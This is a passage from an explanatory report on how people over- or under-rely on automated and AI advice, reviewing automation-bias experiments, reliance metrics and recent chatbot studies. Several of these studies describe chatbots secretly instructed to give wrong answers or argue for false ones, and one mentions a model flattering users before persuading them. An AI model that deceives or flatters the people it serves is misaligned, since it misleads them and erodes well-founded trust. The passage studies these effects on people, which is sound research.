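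The signal has this effect because it gives the user two values of *p* instead of one. It divides 100 answers, each with a 10% chance of being wrong on average, into 20 marked answers with a 40% chance and 80 others with a 2.5% chance. If an error wastes 20 minutes, and a check takes two minutes and finds four errors in five, checking an average answer saves 1.6 minutes. That is less than the check takes, so a user who has only the warning should check nothing, even if they believe it completely. Checking a marked answer saves 6.4 minutes, so a user who has the signal should check the 20 marked answers and no others, for a net gain of 88 minutes over the 100 answers.

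A general warning still helps a person who thought the chatbot was never wrong. If each error wastes an hour, checking all 100 answers saves 280 minutes overall, which a person unaware of the errors would have missed. Even here, the signal does better, saving 344 minutes with a fifth of the checks. Once the user knows that about one answer in ten is wrong, they learn nothing new from seeing the same warning again.

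*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) develops this idea formally for systems that can get two assessments of each answer: a fallible score that takes few resources and a reliable verdict that takes many. With two suitable thresholds, the system accepts answers that score above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one and uses the reliable check for those in between. A chatbot user could treat a confidence signal the same way and look elsewhere at once when it shows very low confidence.

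All of this depends on how well the signal separates wrong answers from right ones. A chatbot that marked 20 answers at random would mark two errors on average, and its users would be no better off than with the warning alone. The type of error may also limit how well users can judge when to rely on an answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to spot, from random ones, which have no identifiable pattern. If all of an adviser's errors were random, users would do best to follow it always if it was right more often than they were, and never if it was right less often.

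### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

Researchers who want to know whether people rely on AI appropriately often count how many right and wrong pieces of advice they accept. Schemmer and colleagues object that such counts do not separate people who judged the advice from people who would have given the same answer anyway. They therefore have participants answer first, show them the AI's advice and let them revise their answer. They then calculate two rates, leaving out the cases in which the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong:

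- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the participant switched to the AI's answer, among those where the AI was right and the participant's first answer was wrong.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the participant kept their own answer, among those where the participant was right and the AI was wrong.

Imagine a person who answers 40 true-or-false questions. In 16 cases, the person and the AI are both right, and in four they are both wrong. In 12 cases, only the AI is right, and the person switches to its answer in six, so relative AI reliance is 50%. In the remaining eight, only the person is right, and they keep their own answer in six, so relative self-reliance is 75%. If the person never changes an answer the AI agrees with, they end with 28 right answers, compared with 24 on their own.

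The table compares this person with two others who face the same questions and give the same first answers. The second person has become warier of everything the AI says and follows it half as often, whether it is right or wrong. The third follows it as often as the first person does, but only when it is right.

| | Switched when only the AI was right | Kept own answer when only the person was right | Followed the AI when the two disagreed | Right answers in the end |
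|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 6 of 12 (50%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 8 of 20 | 28 of 40 |
| Warier of everything | 3 of 12 (25%) | 7 of 8 (88%) | 4 of 20 | 26 of 40 |
| Better at telling | 8 of 12 (67%) | 8 of 8 (100%) | 8 of 20 | 32 of 40 |

Relying less on an AI does not necessarily make a person's reliance better calibrated. The wary person accepts one fewer wrong answer than the first person but rejects three more right ones. An experimenter who recorded only how often people accepted wrong answers would report an improvement, even though the wary person gets fewer questions right. The third person relies on the AI at least as much as the first and does much better.

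Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that a change to a system can raise people's accuracy just by making them follow more of its advice, without making them better at judging which advice is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found something similar. Adding explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often participants followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the higher score is not evidence that participants got better at telling the two apart.

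Keeping the two rates separate makes such cases easier to see. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of the reviews the researchers had selected. For half the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to adopt right advice but less likely to resist wrong advice.

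Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach and ten used an older one that considers only the advice and the final answer. The choice affects the results. Under Schemmer and colleagues' approach, the AI misled the first person in the table twice, but under the older approach this person overrelied six times, because the four cases in which both the person and the AI were wrong also count.

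### Separating too much reliance from misplaced reliance

Both approaches grade a decision by how it turned out, which can be unfair to the person who made it. Fok and Weld describe an AI that is right 99.999% of the time advising a person who is right 60% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI when it is wrong, the usual definition counts this as overreliance, even though following it was sensible. Fok and Weld prefer to grade the strategy, and call reliance appropriate when the person follows the AI in cases where it can be expected to do better than they would. The rule for checking also grades the strategy, so a user who skips the check on the program setting has decided correctly even though the answer will be wrong one time in 20.

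Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this idea into a measure. They define reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person follows the AI. They then compare the person's score on the task with the scores of two imaginary decision-makers who use the available information as well as possible. The first can follow the AI as often as is useful, while the second must follow it exactly as often as the person did but can choose the best cases.

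The first person in the table got 28 questions right. If we assume for simplicity that there was enough information to tell who was right in every disagreement, the unrestricted decision-maker follows the AI in 12 of the 20 disagreements and gets 36 right. The restricted one may follow the AI only eight times, chooses eight cases in which it is right, and gets 32. The person therefore got eight fewer right than the unrestricted decision-maker. Four of those were lost by following the AI too seldom, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and four by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

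Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the number of correct answers an ideal combination of person and AI could gain over the better of the two alone. The AI alone gets 28 right, so the possible gain is eight answers and each loss is 0.5. Together the losses equal the whole possible gain, so the person has done no better than someone who always follows the AI.

The distinction changes how to interpret a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from an American law-school admission test with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that the AI's explanations did not help because the explanations led people to rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people had followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it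 on the wrong questions, so making people more suspicious of the AI in general would have helped them little.

The size of that discrimination loss is uncertain, because nobody knows how well an ideal reasoner could have told the good advice from the bad. In their main estimate, Guo and colleagues assume the correct choice was knowable in every case, which gives the largest possible loss. They report that a more conservative estimate led to the same conclusions.

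These measures fit chatbots only partly. Schemmer and colleagues' rates require the person to answer first, but people often ask a chatbot because they don't have an answer. Schoeffer and colleagues note that committing to an answer first may also anchor people to it. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a chatbot's answer may be partly right, whereas most experiments let people only accept or reject it. Guo and colleagues' method also assumes a choice between the person's answer and the AI's. Neither this method nor Schemmer and colleagues' rates record whether the person checked the AI's answer.

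## Why do people rely too much on automated advice?

Much of what researchers know about overreliance comes from studying pilots, plant operators and doctors, who worked with fallible machines decades before chatbots appeared. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley sorted how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch a machine on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor the machine poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting a machine that would have helped, often because of false alarms. If a fault is present in one check out of 1,000, an alarm that catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the other checks will give about ten false alarms for every correct one, and operators learn to ignore it.

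Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate whatever they can without considering how people will perform afterwards, leaving the operator with the remaining tasks. Much the same happens when a chatbot writes the whole answer and the user is left to catch the mistakes. The research on misuse suggests that people are bad at catching them.

### Missing what the machine misses

In *Automation*, a report for NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier and other colleagues, Skitka distinguishes two errors that automated aids can cause. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

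To measure both, Skitka had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges for readings in the red zone, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, but that the gauges and other instruments were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

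| Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 for which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" is what remains of the unaided group's total after subtracting the rows above it.)

The aid helped its users on balance. It enabled them to handle about 11 events they would otherwise have gotten wrong, but it also led them to mishandle about six, nearly all of which they would have handled correctly without it. On average, they followed 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, and only one person followed none.

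These participants resembled warned chatbot users, except that they had an infallible source on the same screen. Nearly all of them remembered that the aid was imperfect, and they estimated that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. In Lee and See's terms, they trusted the aid too little and still relied on it when it was wrong, so lowering their trust further might not have solved the problem. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and Skitka asked about attitudes after the flights, but it suggests that some participants had left the monitoring to the aid.

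A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Some students flew in pairs, with both members responsible for monitoring. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Skitka also varied the training: one group learned that they could check the instructions, another that they must, and a third that people tend to over-rely on such aids and make these two errors. The second crew member and the "Verify" prompt made no measurable difference to either error. None of the training reduced omission errors, and only the training about over-reliance significantly reduced commission errors, from 3.84 out of six to 2.59. Even that group followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

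The students flew for course credit and had little to lose, but Skitka reports that a parallel study with pilots also found the bias in two-person crews. The experiments don't establish how commission errors come about. A person may never look at the gauge, or may look at it and believe the aid instead. A reminder to verify could help in the first case, but it may not help in the second because the person has already checked the gauge.

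### Watching a machine that seldom fails

An earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) helps explain omission errors. They also used a flight simulation, in which participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for engine malfunctions. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of the malfunctions. For others, its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the steady system were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was their only task, participants did it well whether the system was steady or not. The researchers called the lapse complacency, though participants may also have been dividing limited attention among their tasks.

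That experiment compared steady with changing reliability, so it doesn't by itself show what happens as errors become rarer. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), a doctoral thesis that includes a systematic review, cites several studies in which people monitored a system less well when it was highly but not perfectly reliable. Performance was sometimes better with less reliable systems because people stayed alert. If the same holds for chatbots, users will catch a smaller share of errors as the models improve.

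Some of this decline would be sensible. Under the rule for checking, a two-minute check that catches 80% of errors is worth making when one answer in 20 is wrong and an error would waste more than 50 minutes. If only one answer in 200 is wrong, the error would have to waste more than eight hours. Users can also catch a smaller share of errors and still end up with fewer false beliefs. Suppose a chatbot gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, and its user checks half the answers and finds every error in them. The user accepts about 25 wrong answers. If the chatbot improves to five errors in 1,000 and the user now checks only one answer in ten, they accept between four and five. They are misled far less often, even though their rate of overreliance, the share of wrong answers they accept, has risen from 50% to 90%.

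A user who has got out of the habit of checking may miss errors in answers that are still worth checking. A ten-hour wait for a missed ferry is still just above the new threshold, and a wrong dose of medicine is far above it. A user who deliberately skips only trivial checks will still check answers where such errors are possible.

### Doctors with computer advice

Wrong computer output can mislead even people with relevant expertise. Goddard pooled four studies that compared health professionals who received wrong output with a control group that did not. In three of them, doctors interpreted electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, with or without a computer's reading. Participants made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 cases (54%) with the wrong output and 172 of 407 cases (42%) without it. Wrong output raised the risk of a wrong decision by an estimated 26%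 (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

Roughly 42 of the 54 errors per 100 cases would have happened without the computer, so it was responsible for only a minority of the wrong decisions. This is presumably because the cases the software got wrong were also hard for doctors. The estimate is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. In the fourth study, nurses looked for mistakes in drug-infusion orders that were either computer-generated or handwritten, which is quite different from receiving advice. Goddard calls the analysis small and indicative.

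Counting how often people abandon a right answer after seeing the computer's advice isolates its influence better. In four other studies in the review, clinicians answered before and after consulting a system, and in 6% to 11% of cases they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Where Goddard reports both improvements and new errors, the systems still helped overall. In one study, 12% of cases went from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong. In another, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though clinicians abandoned a correct answer in 7% of cases.

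A more recent experiment found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

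Those drops measure the difference in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions, so they include the help from right ones and exaggerate the harm of wrong ones compared with working alone. But the very experienced group lost much less accuracy than the others on the same images and suggestions, so expertise seems to have given some protection, though far from complete. Most people who consult a chatbot about a mammogram have no such expertise.

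### When checking seems worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort of checking automated advice against what they stand to gain, though not necessarily consciously. This would explain overreliance without assuming that people are lazy or easily awed by machines. It also implies that people should overrely less when checking becomes easier or when a right answer becomes more valuable.

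Researchers had hoped that people would catch more errors if an AI explained its answers, but experiments had mostly found no such benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that in these experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so the explanations gave people little new reason to check.

The researchers used mazes so that they could vary the two kinds of effort separately. Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to find the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot tests. Participants practised with feedback on their answers, then did the test mazes without feedback.

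In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only the exit the AI suggested. The others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. It reduced overreliance on the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), where following the path saved the most work.

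A second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, left, up, right". These contained the same information but were tedious to follow, and people accepted wrong exits about as often as they did with no explanation. A third study made errors easy to see by turning the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

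In the fourth study, 114 participants earned one cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and they accepted fewer wrong exits when the reward was higher. In the last study, participants chose between doing a maze with the suggestion alone for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits. The price changed after each choice until it settled at what the explanation was worth to them. Participants valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more work. They gave up about 17 more credits for the highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

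The studies make a good case that overreliance changes with effort and reward, at least in a maze task. But the explanations they gave participants were unrealistically helpful, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A chatbot that invents a date can support it with an invented event that is just as plausible, and a user who reads that explanation spends effort without getting any closer to finding the error.

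Effort also explains only part of what happened in Skitka's simulator. The gauges were easy to read, but looking at them took attention away from the joystick, and participants earned nothing extra for getting an event right, so skipping the check fits the cost-benefit account. The failure of the "Verify" prompt fits too, because the prompt made checking neither easier nor more rewarding. But training people about the bias reduced commission errors, even though it didn't make checking easier or more rewarding either. People may weigh effort and reward sensibly but start with a poor idea of how likely they are to be misled.

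### Abandoning a machine that errs

People also sometimes rely too little on automated advice. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict how well business students had done, using details from their applications. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes. Some participants first saw how the model performed on 15 students, some made their own forecasts and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. All then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. In other versions, participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers or chose between the model's forecasts and another person's.

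The model made better forecasts than people in all five studies. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students, and nearly twice as large in forecasts about airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of those who saw both the model's results and a human's, 83% saw the model do better, yet this group was still among the least likely to bet on it.

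Participants seem to have judged the two forecasters by different standards. In all four studies that tested this, they lost confidence in the model after seeing it make mistakes, but they lost confidence in a human who made larger mistakes in only one. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to drivers who excuse their own bad choice of route but stop trusting a navigation system that makes the same error.

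Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, an effect the researchers named algorithm appreciation. In their experiments, people estimated quantities or made forecasts, received advice and could then adjust their answers. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

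The two results are compatible. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, participants who had not seen the model perform were more confident in its forecasts than in the human's, which is what Logg and colleagues would expect. Aversion set in after people saw the model err. The aversion was stronger when the alternative was their own judgement rather than a stranger's, although that comparison is between separate experiments. Self-confidence matters too. When Dietvorst and colleagues made the bonus easier to earn, participants became more confident in their own forecasts and chose the model less.

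Being able to change the advice may also matter. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users can also edit an answer, keep half of it or ask again. When they ask about an unfamiliar subject and have no competing answer in mind, they are usually in the circumstances that favour algorithm appreciation.

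### From cockpits to chatbots

People who use chatbots face all the pressures that produced overreliance in these experiments. They are often busy with something else, the answer arrives at once, and checking it takes effort. Their task is also harder in several ways than the one Skitka's students faced.

The students had gauges that were always right and took a glance to read. The nearest equivalent for checking a chatbot's answer may be a library catalogue or a phone call, and sometimes there is none. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also take chatbots' advice on life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgements, which have no agreed standard of correctness. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave open whether their results would extend to open-ended tasks. A maze has one correct exit, but a page of advice about a tenancy dispute may be sound except for one sentence, and a user who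 checks three other sentences will be falsely reassured.

A chatbot's language may also lead people to rely on it too much. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that users mistake polished style for reliability, and that citations, orderly structure and a confident tone make an answer look like an expert's. They also worry that a chatbot that tends to agree with its users will discourage them from questioning their beliefs. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly. Automation bias clearly doesn't require fluent language. The aid in Skitka's simulator only gave instructions to press buttons, and participants followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

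A chatbot's reliability changes with the subject, usually with no outward sign, so users cannot learn a single error rate for it. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment, people stayed watchful when the system's reliability changed, but they could see the engine malfunctions it had missed. Changes in reliability that users cannot see are unlikely to keep them watchful.

Perhaps the most important difference is feedback. Yarza Navarro-Schär explains that people can correct their expectations of a system only if using it gives them enough information about where it performs well and where it falls short. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the true result after every practice forecast, but a person who asks a chatbot when a treaty was signed and gets the wrong year will probably never find out. Most errors therefore go unnoticed and don't make users averse to the chatbot.

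Users notice a chatbot's errors mainly on subjects they know well, or on simple puzzles where the mistake is obvious, so the errors they see are a biased sample. They may then stop using the chatbot for things it does reliably. On subjects they know little about, it can be wrong for months without giving them any reason to doubt it.

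## How often do chatbot users accept wrong answers, and do they check?

Ordinary users seldom find out which of a chatbot's answers were wrong, but researchers can plant wrong answers and count how often people accept them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report that people followed a chatbot in about 93% of cases when it was right and in nearly 80% when it was wrong.

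### Following right and wrong answers

Shaw and Nave, at the University of Pennsylvania, used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which tend to prompt an intuitive wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles unaided, and another 238 could open a chat with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the intuitive wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

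The 93% and 80% figures cover only the puzzles for which people chose to open the chat, slightly more than half of the total. When the assistant's answer was wrong, people opened the chat for 52.8% of puzzles and followed the answer in 79.8% of those cases, or about 42% of all puzzles where the assistant was wrong.

Many of the people who followed the assistant's wrong answers would have been wrong anyway, because its wrong answer was the one people are tempted to give without help. Unaided participants solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the assistant solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so with a wrong assistant they solved about 14 fewer puzzles per 100 than unaided participants did. If people would have done equally well unaided whether or not they opened the chat, then roughly 27 of every 80 wrong answers they followed replaced a right answer,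 and the rest replaced a mistake they would have made by themselves.

Access to the assistant also made people more confident in their answers. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% in the unaided group, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But they recorded whether people followed the answers, not how closely they examined them. Someone who worked through the explanation and found it convincing counts the same as someone who copied the answer after a glance.

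Two further experiments, with 485 and 450 people, changed the conditions. The table gives the share of the assistant's answers that people followed once they had opened the chat.

| Shaw and Nave's experiments | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
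| Third, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The time limit made people solve fewer puzzles but had no clear effect on how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong answers twice as often as the control group and accepted slightly more right ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

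The rewarded group had also become better at the puzzles themselves. Everyone had to do one puzzle without the assistant, and 64% of the rewarded group solved it, compared with 42% of the control group. When the assistant was wrong, the rewarded group solved 45.5% of puzzles, still about 19 percentage points below their rate without it. Because the experiment combined money with feedback, it cannot show which of the two helped.

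### Learning from a chatbot's record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of feedback without paying participants for accuracy. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and stated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of these with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true. The instructions warned participants that the adviser "may not always be correct" and told them to think critically.

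The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all four, two or none of them. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants switched to its answer.

| Jones and colleagues' experiments | Feedback after each answer | Adviser right in all four | Right in two | Right in none |
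|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: model | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: model | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: model | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. They were unsure about the final question, with an average confidence of 21%. They relied less on a model with a bad record, but 61% of those who saw it argue for the wrong answer four times in a row still let it change their minds. Not all of these switches were mistakes, since the model was right about half of the final questions.

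The second experiment repeated the procedure with 128 students who got no feedback. The model persuaded about nine in ten of them, whether it had always been right or always wrong.

In the third experiment, with 420 students, the final question was the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The model always argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was an error. With feedback, 67% of participants switched when the model had a perfect record, and 21% switched when it had a record of errors. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Other participants had no conversation and saw only a line naming the supposedly correct answer. Across all conditions, 17% of them adopted the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

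Participants' failure to adjust without feedback is partly due to the study's design. The researchers balanced the first four questions so that each participant had answered two correctly and the model agreed with the participant on two, however accurate the model was. Participants therefore couldn't judge the model's accuracy from how often it disagreed with them. In ordinary life, people who are usually right about a subject can do this, because a chatbot that keeps contradicting them is probably a poor source.

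Participants noticed some signs of quality but did not act on them. In the second experiment, they judged that the always-right model had made fewer errors than the always-wrong one, but they followed both equally often. In the first, most participants followed the always-wrong model's advice, then gave it an average of 2.5 out of 7 when asked whether they would follow its advice in a real situation. Like the students in Skitka's simulator, they often followed advice they did not fully trust.

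Being sure of the right answer gave people some protection against false claims. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which a model's record could not have influenced the result. They estimated that true claims were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones for people who were 90% confident in their first answer, but only about one point more persuasive for people who were 50% confident. Confidence was still a poor guide to who was right, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

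### Chatbots compared with human advisers

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues gave 263 adults recruited online an adviser, either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant, without telling them which. All received feedback. Across the five conversations, participants ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time, including conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, before it had a track record, the model persuaded 83% of participants and the humans persuaded 50%.

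A good record also increased the model's persuasiveness more than that of human advisers. In the final conversation, the model persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, which is not a reliable difference.

This does not mean that people would follow a chatbot over a doctor or a physics teacher, because the human advisers had no special knowledge. The researchers assigned positions at random, so in 48% of conversations the advisers had to argue against their own first answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. Participants who discounted their advice may have been responding sensibly to weak arguments.

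High initial reliance matters more for ordinary users. Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on a model from the first conversation and cut back only when feedback exposed its errors. They had expected people to start out wary and trust the model more as it proved reliable.

### When the model knows more than its user gets from it

Users can also do badly with a model that performs well alone. Blanchard and colleagues review a trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public had to identify the condition in medical scenarios and decide what to do about it. Some had help from a leading language model, while others used whatever resources they normally would. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people with a model's help did worse at both tasks than the models did alone, and no better than people without that help.

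The models' mistakes can't explain that gap, since the same models did better on their own. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that it can arise from the interaction. For example, a user might leave out an important symptom or overlook the right condition among several suggestions. The trial does not measure overreliance, because ignoring a right suggestion counts against a user just as accepting a wrong one does. But it shows that a model's score on medical questions can greatly overstate how well its users will answer them.

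### What makes people more accepting

A conversational style makes false information more believable. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who believed they were testing a new health assistant. Each participant sent one prompt and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. Participants found the information more credible in the more conversational style, even when it was far-fetched, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. They only rated what they read, so the experiment measured trust, not whether anyone would act on the advice.

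Liao and Sundar also gave some participants a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. One group had to click it to continue, a second could choose whether to click it, a third saw only an icon warning of possible errors, and a fourth saw neither. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Those who chose to click may have done so partly because they already had doubts. Because all the information was false, the experiment cannot show whether the button would also have helped people recognise true information.

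Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied chatbot warmth when people could look things up. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page. One question was which animals other than primates were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. Three of the chatbot's answers were wrong. For some participants it wrote neutrally, and for others it opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional words.

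The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot, and Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance. But the estimated effect of warmth on agreement with right answers was nearly as large and only just missed statistical significance, so warmth may have made people more willing to accept any answer. It had no statistically significant effect on how many questions they got right.

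Prior trust had a similar double effect. Participants who said they trusted chatbots more were more likely to agree with the answer, which made them more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Because half of the answers were wrong, these effects roughly cancelled out. If the chatbot had been right nine times in ten, the trusting participants would probably have done better overall. However, Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so the task may have influenced it.

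Jones and colleagues found that people were more likely to end up agreeing with a model that flattered them in its first message. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they could not establish that it caused the agreement. In the same study, people who described themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than others, but people who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade. Shaw and Nave also found that people who enjoy thinking hard did better when the assistant was wrong.

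### Who says they check, and who does

Most regular chatbot users say they check the answers they get. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them students and nearly all weekly or daily users. About 67% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, and about 10% disagreed. Asked what they always verify, 68% chose factual content, 52% numbers, 48% output for work and 37% creative ideas. Only 8.5% said they rarely verify anything.

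These priorities make sense because a factual error usually does more harm than a weak idea for a poem. Several respondents also gave mathematics and invented references as reasons for doubt, so they knew something about where chatbots go wrong.

Yazan and colleagues had participants install a browser extension that logged the pages they visited during the task, and each question came with a button that opened a web search. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited at least one page for every question that was not an AI tool, and 63 never visited such a page. Only 54 checked some answers this way but not others. Thirteen percent of participants consulted nothing beyond the answer on the page, not even an AI tool or a follow-up question to the chatbot.

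In Pyae's survey, 68% said they always verify factual content. The closest comparison is Yazan and colleagues' experiment, in which 41% looked beyond AI for all six factual questions. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, nearly half of the participants who had the option to check did so, although it took only a click. Both experiments made checking unusually easy, which should have raised the share who checked.

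The gap could reflect differences between the studies as well as exaggeration. Pyae surveyed mainly young students of technical subjects, while Yazan and colleagues' participants averaged 46 years old and were answering someone else's questions for a small fee. A person who doesn't check a quiz answer about plant biodiversity may still look up the dose of their own medicine. However, people often describe their own habits too favourably, and Pyae acknowledges that risk.

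The two studies also had different findings on trust and checking. Pyae found no detectable association between how much people trust chatbots and how often they say they check. One respondent wrote that they usually trusted the chatbot when they had given it all the necessary data, but always checked the response. Pyae measured trust and checking with a single question each, which makes a real association harder to detect. Excluding five people who gave identical responses throughout revealed a weak negative association, but it could still be due to chance. In Yazan and colleagues' browsing records, people with more trust were much less likely to look beyond AI sources. These records are better evidence of what people do, at least in a quiz.

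Which answers people checked matters more than how often they checked. Participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment were no more likely to look beyond AI sources when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Most either checked every answer or checked none. Those who checked everything spent half their effort on right answers, while those who checked nothing had no chance of finding a page that contradicted the chatbot. Participants checked somewhat more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but this judgement was unreliable because it made them more likely to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

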